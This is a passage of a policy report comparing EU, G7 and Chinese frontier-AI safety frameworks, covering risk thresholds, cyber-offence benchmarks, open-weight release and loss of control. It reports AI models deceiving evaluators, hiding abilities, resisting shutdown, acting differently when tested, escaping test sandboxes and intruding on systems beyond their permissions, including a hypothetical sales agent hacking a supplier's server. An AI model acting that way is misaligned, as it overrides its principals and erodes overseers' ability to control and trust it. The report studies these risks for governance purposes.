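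After adding the new safeguards, the company reassesses the risk and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw it if it is already on the market. The rule also applies to development, so a finding of unacceptable risk can stop further training as well as a launch.

Under the EU Code, a company should give the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases a model. The company explains in the report why the risk is acceptable and what would make that reasoning no longer hold. It includes all the relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The regulator can use the samples to check things the scores don't show, such as whether the model was unable to carry out an attack or refused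 to try. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. Companies must normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

The duties continue after release. If the model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days if the result is serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The company must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

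### Aims and procedures

The Hiroshima Code's list of risks covers cyberattacks in one sentence. Developers commit to paying attention to how a system could help someone find or exploit vulnerabilities, while remembering that the same abilities can be useful for defence. The G7 leaves developers to decide how to pursue this aim, whereas the EU Code attaches a procedure, a document and often a deadline to most of its aims.

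| | Hiroshima Code | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | At several checkpoints, particularly before release | Full assessment before release, with lighter tests at points that the company sets in advance |
| Who tests | The developer and independent outsiders | The developer and independent outsiders, with two exceptions for the outsiders |
| When to stop | When a system poses "substantial risks" | When the risk is unacceptable under the company's own criteria |
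| Report on a new model | Public transparency report | Model Report to the AI Office, and a public summary where necessary |
| Incidents | Share relevant information | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Security | "Robust" controls | Protection against at least insiders and a group of about ten professionals with up to €1 million |

The two codes differ most in precision on security and incidents, where a regulator could check a signatory's conduct against a number. They differ less on the decision to release a model. Many of the EU commitments rest on words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most developers already accept as best practice. A company that only copies its competitors may therefore fall short, but it will be hard to prove where the forefront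 lies.

The Hiroshima Code also covers the marking of AI-generated content so that users can recognise it, which the EU Code barely addresses. It is arguably stricter about publication too, because developers should publish a report on every significant new release, whereas an EU signatory has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Can anyone rely on the Hiroshima reports?

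The main weakness of the Hiroshima scheme is that nobody verifies what companies report. The OECD itself warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification and also found the reports hard to compare. The 24 reports they reviewed ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. A reader comparing how thoroughly two developers tested for cyber misuse could easily find a general policy in one report and an account of an actual test in the other. It was also unclear whether the organisations were writing for customers, researchers or governments.

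The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of recognised participants if the organisation's report is inaccurate or its conduct does not match the report. A false statement could therefore damage a company's reputation, but the threat is weak because the OECD does not look for false statements itself, and outsiders can rarely see how a company tests its models.

Another argument for the scheme is its reach. Bogen and colleagues found that the flexible format let very different organisations take part, and that writing the report could help a company coordinate its own work on risk. Stricter rules might drive some organisations away. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed eleven participants and consulted other stakeholders, their proposal to rank or score the reports met with objections.

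These are good reasons to keep the scheme, but they do not make the reports reliable evidence that a model is safe. Bogen and colleagues themselves doubt that public reporting alone can ensure thorough risk management. Version 2.0 should make model developers easier to compare, because they now answer questions designed for their role, but it does not address verification.

### Burden and self-chosen limits in the EU Code

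The EU Code has almost the opposite problem, because it requires a lot of work even from a large laboratory. A signatory has to write a framework, test for weeks, find outside evaluators, report on each model and keep much of the documentation for ten years. The code also creates work for the AI Office, which has to read the results.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting thought the work was justified for the most advanced models but worried that it would be required for too many others. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had drafted the text for about 5 to 15 providers. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered only a handful of models when the EU adopted the Act. By July 2025, the chairs were citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

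They asked the Commission to narrow the group rather than weaken the commitments, for example by raising the threshold, adding a test based on capabilities, or giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Narrowing the group seems right, since most of the commitments make little sense for a model well behind the frontier. They also wanted regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years, and a staff of 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

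The EU Code already eases some of its requirements. Small companies can send less detailed Model Reports. Developers can skip outside evaluation and the six-monthly updates for a model that is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. The Commission also argues that signing involves less paperwork than proving compliance another way. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework that draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, so developers may be able to use some of the same work for both.

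A more serious objection is that the EU Code requires risk tiers but lets each developer decide where to set them. Two companies could test equally capable models, and one could find the risk of cyberattacks acceptable while the other withheld its model. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to choose a lenient limit.

AI Frontiers answers that a company must choose measurable tiers in advance, so it cannot invent a convenient standard when a model is ready to launch. The company must also justify its choice to the AI Office. These requirements do constrain the company, but they affect when it chooses its tiers more than which tiers it chooses, so it could still set a limit that is too high.

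A signatory may later update its framework, and could in principle raise a tier shortly before a release. It would have to explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The public might never see that version, because companies have to publish summaries only if doing so is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. They have room to argue that it isn't, and they may remove commercially sensitive information from whatever they publish. AI Frontiers nonetheless describes the publication of summaries as compulsory.

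## How do Chinese frameworks for frontier models set limits on dangerous capabilities?

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework with one set of limits for every frontier developer to use, whereas the EU Code has each company write its own. Version 2.0 of the framework came out in July 2026. No law requires companies to follow it, and no developer appears to have adopted it as company policy, but it is still the clearest Chinese statement of what should stop a model's release.

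### From a risk to a zone

The framework has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a companion for open-weight models with the same stages. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. The risks include misuse, accidents, loss of control and wider systemic effects.

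A red line marks an outcome that the framework defines as unacceptable, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a red line. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

Assessors judge how close a model is to these lines by considering three factors together. The deployment environment is where the model runs and what controls surround it. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible, especially if it removes an attacker's main obstacle. Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, society's resilience, so the same model could cross a line in a country with badly protected hospital networks but not in one with good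 defences.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers repeat the analysis throughout a model's life. Before development, they should predict the model's capabilities from scaling laws, which relate the resources used in training to performance. They should then test the model before release and monitor it afterwards.

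The results place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can release a green model with standard precautions. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation, and a red one calls for restrictions on deployment or even further development. The developer should keep reducing and reassessing the risk until it is acceptable, so a model can leave the red zone.

### A biological threat, step by step

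One red line in the first version, as Zhang and colleagues quote it, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Suppose a small group with some laboratory training is trying to produce a dangerous virus, but its experiments keep failing, so it turns to a chatbot that anyone can use without an identity check. The group is the threat source and the chatbot is the deployment environment. The most important capability is troubleshooting, because the group already has instructions but cannot make them work.

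The framework recommends existing benchmarks for this risk, including WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which tests biological research skills. In its own tests, Shanghai AI Laboratory also checks whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols and whether they refuse dangerous requests.

High scores on these tests would be a reasonable trigger for the yellow line. The developer could respond by checking users' identities, filtering questions about pathogens, and limiting who can use the full model. The scores would be weak evidence that the model had crossed the red line, since a model can pass a biology exam without helping anyone grow a virus. Better evidence would come from an experiment in which novices attempt harmless but comparable laboratory work, some with the model and some with only the internet. If the group with the model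 succeeded far more often, the model would be giving novices real help. Zhang and colleagues recommend such "human uplift" studies. The division of evidence between the two lines here is only an illustration.

"Lowering barriers" is still a matter of degree, because textbooks and search engines lower them too. Tse and colleagues suggest measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This makes the red line easier to apply, but if every developer compares its model with the latest one on the market, each increase in risk can look small while the total danger grows. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

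### What changes when anyone can download the model

Most of the safeguards for the yellow zone, such as identity checks and filters, do not work on downloaded copies. These copies keep their safety training, but Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. An attacker can get the model to write those examples.

They therefore recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also recommend that developers test what a skilled team could get the model to do after trying to remove its safeguards. A model could fail this test even if it refuses every dangerous request at release.

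| Zone | Model that the developer hosts | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights with documentation, and monitor the effects |
| Yellow | Add safeguards such as identity checks and filters, and obtain authorisation | Release in stages, give access only to vetted users, or host the model while evaluating whether to publish the weights |
| Red | Restrict deployment or development | Suspend the release |

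Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 resembles the procedure for the yellow zone. Citing misuse risks, the company first gave the model to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that a Chinese developer can delay an open release for safety reasons without giving up on openness. However, Z.AI may not have applied the framework's lines to the model, and it does not promise in the companion to follow them.

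If a model turns out to be in the red zone after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues can suggest only measures that others would take, such as checks by the websites that host copies. They therefore have more confidence in filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since users can't reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. Filtering is among the most durable defences they found, but a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model look it up.

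The companion leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk. This omission is debatable because nobody could switch off every copy of a published model that began to misbehave.

### What the published tests found

Shanghai AI Laboratory published test results alongside the first version of the framework, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The tests covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow zone for self-replication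 or deception.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, covers eight models from Chinese developers and five from American ones, though not every test was run on every model. It updates five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion. Its abstract and introduction report test results without placing the models in zones, so this version is less useful than its predecessor for determining which lines a model has crossed.

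One of their two kinds of cyber test was the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. Models often solved the easier exercises on the first attempt but failed those that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from their own mistakes.

The other test, PACEbench, is closer to a real attack. It has 32 environments: 17 with a single vulnerable machine, seven that mostly mix vulnerable and secure machines, five in which the attacker must use one machine to reach the next, and three behind current firewalls for web applications. The model controls standard hacking tools and gets up to five attempts at each challenge. Liu and colleagues combined the results into a score from 0 to 1 and reported it for ten models, including these six:

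| Model | Single machine | Several machines | Chained machines | Behind a firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

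The models did much worse once they had to work out which machines were vulnerable. None completed the longest attack chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro broke into the first machine in that chain but could not use it to reach the next.

Liu and colleagues write that no model succeeded against a firewall, but their results give three models a score of 0.333, equivalent to one success in three, and the overall scores include it. Getting past up-to-date defences is the kind of evidence that should bring a model closer to a red line. Until Liu and colleagues correct the text or the numbers, nobody should cite the study as proof that the models could not get past a firewall.

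Some results in the other areas were worrying. Models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of their training data was contaminated. Agents that had picked up unsafe habits from their stored memories or tools improved only superficially when researchers reminded them about safety. But a new training method reduced models' shifts in opinion under persuasion by up to 62 per cent.

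### What the tests cannot show

A failed attack on PACEbench shows only that the model failed with one set of tools and a limited number of steps. A criminal group might give the same model better tools, more time or further training. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do in the worst case. They also warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

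The results also go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues stopped adding models on 31 January 2026. By the autumn, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reported that frontier models given explicit instructions and network access had carried out multistep attacks on their own in test networks without active defences. They still could not complete a whole attack on a well-defended target without help. The 2025 finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence is therefore poor evidence about models in late 2026.

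Concordia AI tries to deal with this problem by monitoring models continuously. An early summary of its results, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, gives a "Risk Index" for each of four areas. Over one year, the highest index recorded rose by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. The index stayed low for GPT and Claude models, while it rose early and then fell for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models. GPT and Claude models were the best attackers in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the index evidently reflects the strength of a model's safeguards as well as its dangerous abilities.

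The upward trend continued in 2026. In May, Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the monitoring platform on 19 July and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". This threshold may not be one of the framework's red lines, and part of the increase could come from changes in the new platform, but the announcement is another reason not to rely on the less alarming results of 2025.

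### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese developers have made public safety commitments, but without limits like these. Seventeen signatories, including Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, made the commitments in December 2024 under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, they promised to assess models and services before release, to keep testing them throughout their lives, including by red-teaming, and to set up procedures for promptly fixing vulnerabilities and other risks.

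These are promises to carry out certain activities, so a company could test a model, find that it gives expert help with a biological weapon, and release it without clearly breaking the promise to test.

The companies updated the text in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The new version promises to strengthen assessment of misuse in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a possible reference to catastrophic risks. Five companies that had not signed in December joined, but DeepSeek was absent from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without publishing the results. This is not unusual, as only three of the thirteen Chinese developers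 in a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues had published results of risk evaluations.

Three Chinese companies had already made a stricter promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.AI) joined Western developers in promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three had published such a framework, but neither had several other signatories. Z.AI came closer to keeping its promise in 2026 by co-writing the open-weight companion. It would still need to state which thresholds apply to its own models and what it will do when one reaches them.

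Others may already be using the framework or its tests without saying so. A Tsinghua University publication list credits the 2025 test report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and states that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted it, but does not name them. Adopting a test report is also different from accepting its limits.

### Should China make such policies compulsory?

Zhang and colleagues argue that China should set limits on dangerous capabilities in frontier models. They note that the government itself recognizes the danger, listing AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025. Existing rules require pre-launch assessments and incident reports, but they mainly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues think this leaves China better prepared to respond to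 an AI disaster than to prevent one.

They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to maintain a "frontier safety policy", their name for the safety frameworks that a dozen foreign companies have already published. The idea fits easily into Chinese law, which divides emergency management into four phases:

- Prevention and preparedness: developers set thresholds and safeguards, share information about threats, and open direct channels to the authorities.
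- Monitoring and early warning: they test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while computing providers look for AI systems copying themselves.
- Response and rescue: they fix the fault, report it, and restrict or suspend access to the model.
- Recovery and reconstruction: they investigate what went wrong without looking for someone to blame, update their policies, and rehearse for the next incident.

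TC260 already uses the same four phases in its emergency guidelines for generative AI, and its standard for generative AI services contains numerical test requirements, so the proposal would extend familiar procedures to new dangers. Events in early 2026 also support preparing in advance. Chinese companies and local governments rushed to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators quickly restricted it in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, but it was already in wide use by then.

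One objection is that such policies often don't survive commercial pressure. Anthropic, which wrote the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development without adequate safeguards in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to put the requirements into law, so that a company can't withdraw them by itself. That is a good answer to the problem of individual companies, but a government might weaken its law if it fears falling behind other countries.

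Open-weight models pose a bigger difficulty because suspending access, a central part of the response phase, does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. China therefore has to rely mainly on the prevention phase, including a decision before release about whether the weights should be public.

### Common limits and company limits

The Concordia–Shanghai red lines in the Chinese framework are public, set outside the individual developer, and the same for every developer, so outsiders can criticise a lenient limit and compare two companies against it. This avoids the main weakness of the EU Code, whose signatories choose their own limits and may not have to publish them. But the EU Code requires tiers that a company can measure, while whether a model has crossed a red line about "lowering barriers" is more open to dispute.

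Under both the EU Code and the Chinese framework, a developer should hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable. An EU signatory must also explain its decision to the AI Office, and is still bound by the AI Act if it abandons the Code. A Chinese developer breaks no rule by ignoring a red line, and may never have told anyone that it tested the model.

If China only required each company to write a frontier safety policy, the requirement would have legal force, but China could face the same problem as Europe, where companies choose their own limits. Regulators could avoid this by setting common red lines as a minimum and letting developers adopt stricter ones. They would first have to turn the existing red lines into tests that independent assessors could agree on.

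## Which risks do the documents have in common?

All four documents cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and some form of manipulation. They overlap less on bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. The same label sometimes refers to different dangers in different documents.

In the table, "procedure" means that the document sets out steps for handling the risk, or the class of risks it belongs to, even if those steps are voluntary. "Named only" means that the document mentions the risk but gives only general advice, such as testing before release. The references are to sections of the TC260 Framework, stages of the Concordia–Shanghai framework, actions of the Hiroshima Code and appendices of the EU Code's safety chapter.

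| Risk | TC260 Framework 3.0 | Concordia–Shanghai framework | Hiroshima Code | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Procedure (from version 2.0) | Procedure for biological and chemical threats (stage 2); no red line for the others | Named only (action 1) | Procedure (Appendix 1.4) |
| Cyberattack | Procedure (2.2.3, 3.2) | Procedure (stage 2) | Named only (action 1) | Procedure (Appendix 1.4) |
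| Loss of control | Procedure (1.5, 2.1.1(d), 3.1) | Procedure (stage 2) | Named only, as self-replication (action 1) | Procedure (Appendix 1.4) |
| Manipulation | Procedure (2.2.2(c), 3.2) | Procedure (stage 2) | Named only, as disinformation (action 1) | Procedure (Appendix 1.4) |
| Bias | Procedure (2.1.2(b), 3.1) | Absent from the red lines (stage 2) | Procedure (action 11) | Named only (Appendix 1.1) |
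| Privacy | Procedure (2.1.3(e)–(f), 3.1) | Absent from the red lines (stage 2) | Procedure (action 11) | Named only (Appendix 1.1) |
| Jobs and environment | Procedure (2.3, 3.3) | Wider systemic effects named only (stage 1) | Environment named only (action 8); jobs absent | Environment named only (Appendix 1.1); jobs absent |

Chapter 3 of version 3.0 proposes countermeasures for each class of risk, but the full TC260 column does not mean that TC260 has a test for every danger. The weapons entry is based on the wording of version 2.0, although OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that dominate the American debate.

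### Bias, privacy and other everyday harms

According to the Future of Life Institute, every signatory to the EU code must assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. To find other systemic risks, signatories consider what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has.

A company therefore has to put bias through the full procedure only if it concludes that the bias could cause large-scale harm. A model that marks down women's job applications at one firm would probably not qualify, but the same bias in a model that screens applicants for most large employers in a country might. Other European laws cover ordinary cases, such as the data protection rules for privacy.

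TC260 treats these harms as flaws that a developer should expect in any model. Bias can come from the features and weights that designers choose, from poor training data, or from labeling mistakes. The privacy entries cover personal information that a model absorbs and later leaks, and false or incomplete statements about a person. Many English-speaking developers would call the false statements hallucinations and assign them to a different team.

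Oddly, the Hiroshima Code is more specific about bias and privacy violations than about biological weapons. Under action 11, it suggests measures such as managing the quality of training data and checking that a system does not reveal sensitive information. The amount of detail a document gives about a risk is therefore a poor guide to how seriously the risk was taken.

A document may omit a risk without dismissing it. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts in their first assessment. They dropped these topics from the 2026 edition to concentrate on dangers at the frontier of AI and to complement the work of others, including a United Nations scientific panel.

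### Weapons

The EU Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents. A model poses this risk if it makes such weapons significantly easier for malicious people to obtain or use, or significantly increases the damage they could do. The G7 Code also refers to AI lowering the barriers to these weapons, including for non-state groups.

In version 2.0, TC260 explained how a model could provide this help. According to China Daily, the committee warned that training data may contain basic knowledge about weapons, and that some systems also have retrieval tools, which look up documents while the model answers. Extremists or terrorists could use such a system to design and make a weapon.

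One remedy quoted by Sheehan and Singer is to keep sensitive data about weapons out of the training set, which does nothing about retrieval.

The definitions also differ in scope. TC260 includes missiles, which are not on the EU list. The EU Code includes accidents, so it would cover a legitimate laboratory that released a pathogen after following a model's bad advice, whereas the Chinese passage is about terrorists. The Concordia–Shanghai framework has no red line for nuclear or radiological weapons. That is defensible, since getting the material is usually a bigger obstacle to building a nuclear bomb than getting advice, but a developer who also has to satisfy the EU Code would need to address those weapons separately.

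### Cyberattack

The EU Code defines cyber risk as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, by lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing the damage they can do. METR (2025) uses almost the same definition in its template for company frameworks. The definition fits a person who deliberately uses a model to carry out an attack.

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework starts with the same danger. People with little skill can now launch complex attacks by giving AI instructions in ordinary language, and may even be able to build autonomous cyberweapons that spread. The section on cyber risk also covers two other problems.

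TC260 warns that cyber defence is falling behind. Traditional security products look for known samples and follow fixed rules, so they may fail against attacks that adapt. TC260 adds that uneven AI development could upset the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, was more specific the day before TC260 released the text. He wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times (2026). The "malicious actors" in the EU definition could include states, but a company cannot reduce another country's advantage by testing its own model.

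The other problem is an agent that breaks into a system on its own initiative, overstepping the rules to complete a legitimate task. TC260 warns that this could suddenly cause a large incident. In a box on the subject, it cites research and tests in which advanced models completed simulated attacks or got past the restrictions of a test environment. TC260 blames broad permissions combined with weak limits on behaviour, poor isolation and inadequate monitoring.

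Suppose a company asks an agent to collect last year's sales figures, and the agent breaks into a supplier's password-protected server to get them. TC260 would classify this as a cyber risk. Under the EU Code, it would fit better under loss of control, because no attacker has used the model. TC260 lists similar conduct a second time, as unauthorised intrusion, among the inherent flaws of models.

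The classification affects the testing. To find out whether a model could help a criminal, testers tell it to attack something and measure how far it gets. To find out whether it would attack a supplier's server, they have to give it a harmless task in which attacking the server would be a shortcut, and watch what it does. A model that does badly on the first test could still take the shortcut in the second. The safeguards differ too, because a filter that blocks requests for attack code is useless when nobody has made such a request.

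An EU signatory should still catch some of these cases because it must also assess loss of control, and the Future of Life Institute notes that signatories' evaluations should include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. But a company that looked only at the heading "cyber offence" in both documents would wrongly think it had covered all of section 2.2.3.

### Loss of control

TC260's account of this risk has become less speculative. In version 1.0, as Outlook India summarises it, the committee could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added the possibility that a sudden leap in intelligence would come first.

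In version 3.0, TC260 also describes behaviour that developers have already seen. It warns in section 2.1.1(d) that a model pursuing a task may break rules, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security measures. The model may also deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 classes these behaviours as inherent flaws, alongside hallucination, so developers are supposed to look for them in the model itself.

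In a box below the entry, TC260 mentions reported incidents in which models resisted being shut down, behaved differently after recognising a test, or left a test environment and entered outside systems. It attributes them to industry reports but does not name the models or say how often such incidents happened, so they are evidence that the behaviour is possible but poor evidence that it is common. Bengio and colleagues support one part of the account, reporting that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

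TC260 concludes from these cases that people may find it harder to control a model, to interrupt it, and to trust the results of its safety tests. The last problem affects every other risk in the table, because if a model hides its abilities, a good result on a test for biological weapons or cyberattack risk may provide very little evidence that it is safe.

The EU Code similarly defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The 2023 Hiroshima Code is much narrower. It mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, but not models that mislead their testers.

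The Chinese and European texts differ on how severe an incident must be to be covered. An office agent that deletes a folder after its user has told it to stop would fit TC260's entry on unexpected behaviour. It would probably not count as loss of control under the EU Code, because the company could switch it off. This makes the Chinese entry more useful for catching early signs and the EU definition more useful for identifying a disaster.

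Chinese documents also use "loss of control" in other ways. A government policy of May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk for agents, according to Outlook India, and tells developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. There the phrase refers to an agent malfunctioning while it works. In the English wording of version 2.0 quoted by China Daily, TC260 uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about weapons, where the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants.

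To support its principle of human control, version 3.0 of TC260's framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or manage. President Xi Jinping has also supported the principle, saying in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, The Straits Times reported.

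It is less clear which humans are meant to keep control. According to Sheehan and Singer, the fear in Beijing is that AI will escape human control, "and therefore the party's". A shutdown mechanism would address both an official's worry about political order and a scientist's worry about human survival, which helps explain why the two can agree on this part of the text.

### Manipulation

The documents overlap least on manipulation. The EU Code covers models that use persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The Concordia–Shanghai red line on large-scale persuasion is similar. The G7 Code refers to disinformation, which is only one means of manipulation.

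The clearest reference to manipulation in version 3.0 of China's framework is TC260's warning about emotional dependence and manipulation in close contact with robots. For example, a companion robot might talk a lonely man into buying one upgrade after another. His case alone falls outside the EU definition, which covers manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, but the definition might apply if the manufacturer sold a million such robots.

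Version 3.0 also covers influence on whole societies. OhmyNews mentions entries on "cognitive warfare" and on "information cocoons", in which personal choices and algorithms cut people off from other views. These entries are closer to the European concern with protecting voters from deception, but they appear beside threats to the state's ideology, and protecting an official doctrine is a different aim.

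### Do Chinese and American experts agree?

Outlook India quotes Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, as saying that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" and that people differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

The table supports the first half of Tse's claim, with some reservations. His own organisation co-wrote one of the Chinese documents, so that column is weak evidence for his view. The TC260 column, which includes all four severe risks, is better evidence because a state regulator guided the drafting. The G7 and EU columns are limited evidence about the United States, which is only one member of the G7 and had no part in writing the EU Code.

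American companies' own safety frameworks are a more direct test. The Future of Life Institute compared the versions of five companies that were current in 2025:

| Company | Main risks in its framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons and autonomous AI research, with cyber operations under evaluation |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research, with misalignment as an exploratory category |
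| Meta | Cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Malicious use and loss of control |

All five cover weapons and cyberattack in some form, as TC260 does, but they disagree about manipulation. Google DeepMind included it, while Anthropic, an American company, thought experts did not yet understand persuasive models well enough to justify a commitment.

Scientists from both countries have also signed joint warnings. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and others discussed large-scale harm from AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that the participants called for cooperation against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited technical ability might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. This is good evidence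 that those scientists agree, but the four named here started the series of meetings in 2023 because they already shared such concerns.

Other exchanges have produced less agreement. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) published six essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals after talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. One is about differing perceptions of the risk, and another is about whether China and the United States can contain it.

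The second half of Tse's claim is also right, but understated. TC260 counts foreign export controls among the inherent risks of AI, and OhmyNews reports that version 3.0's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The passages on deceptive models show that TC260 fears technology escaping from humans as well as from the order of state and society. OhmyNews draws too sharp a contrast when it attributes the first fear to Americans and the second to China.

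Policy is a better guide to priorities than the table. According to Outlook India, Beijing has been pushing AI into every industry since early 2026 and has not adopted a general slowdown. On the day TC260 released version 3.0, a China Daily editorial dismissed calls by American AI executives to moderate frontier development as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, Channel NewsAsia (2026) reported. A Chinese official can therefore accept that AI might escape human control and still distrust an American proposal to prevent it.

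### From a shared category to shared practice

TC260's framework and the EU code both list deceptive models as a risk, which shows that people in both systems know about the danger and think developers should deal with it, but not that any developer has tested for it. Chinese and European officials can therefore discuss the problem without first arguing about whether it exists.

Two laboratories could both report that they had checked a model for loss of control after running very different tests. One might have told the model to shut down and confirmed that it did, while the other might have given it long tasks with weak supervision and looked for signs of concealment. Only the second test would be much help in identifying a model that behaves well when it detects that it is being observed.

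Few Chinese developers publish their test results, and the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. China has begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India. If the standard includes tests for the behaviour described in version 3.0, companies will have to test for that behaviour as well as recognise it as a risk.

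In August 2026, researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed the sandbox in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Less than a month later, TC260 listed escapes from test environments among the risks in version 3.0 of the framework. The test result is more useful to a developer deciding how to isolate its next model than the presence of the same risk on two lists.

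## How do they differ on what a model may say?

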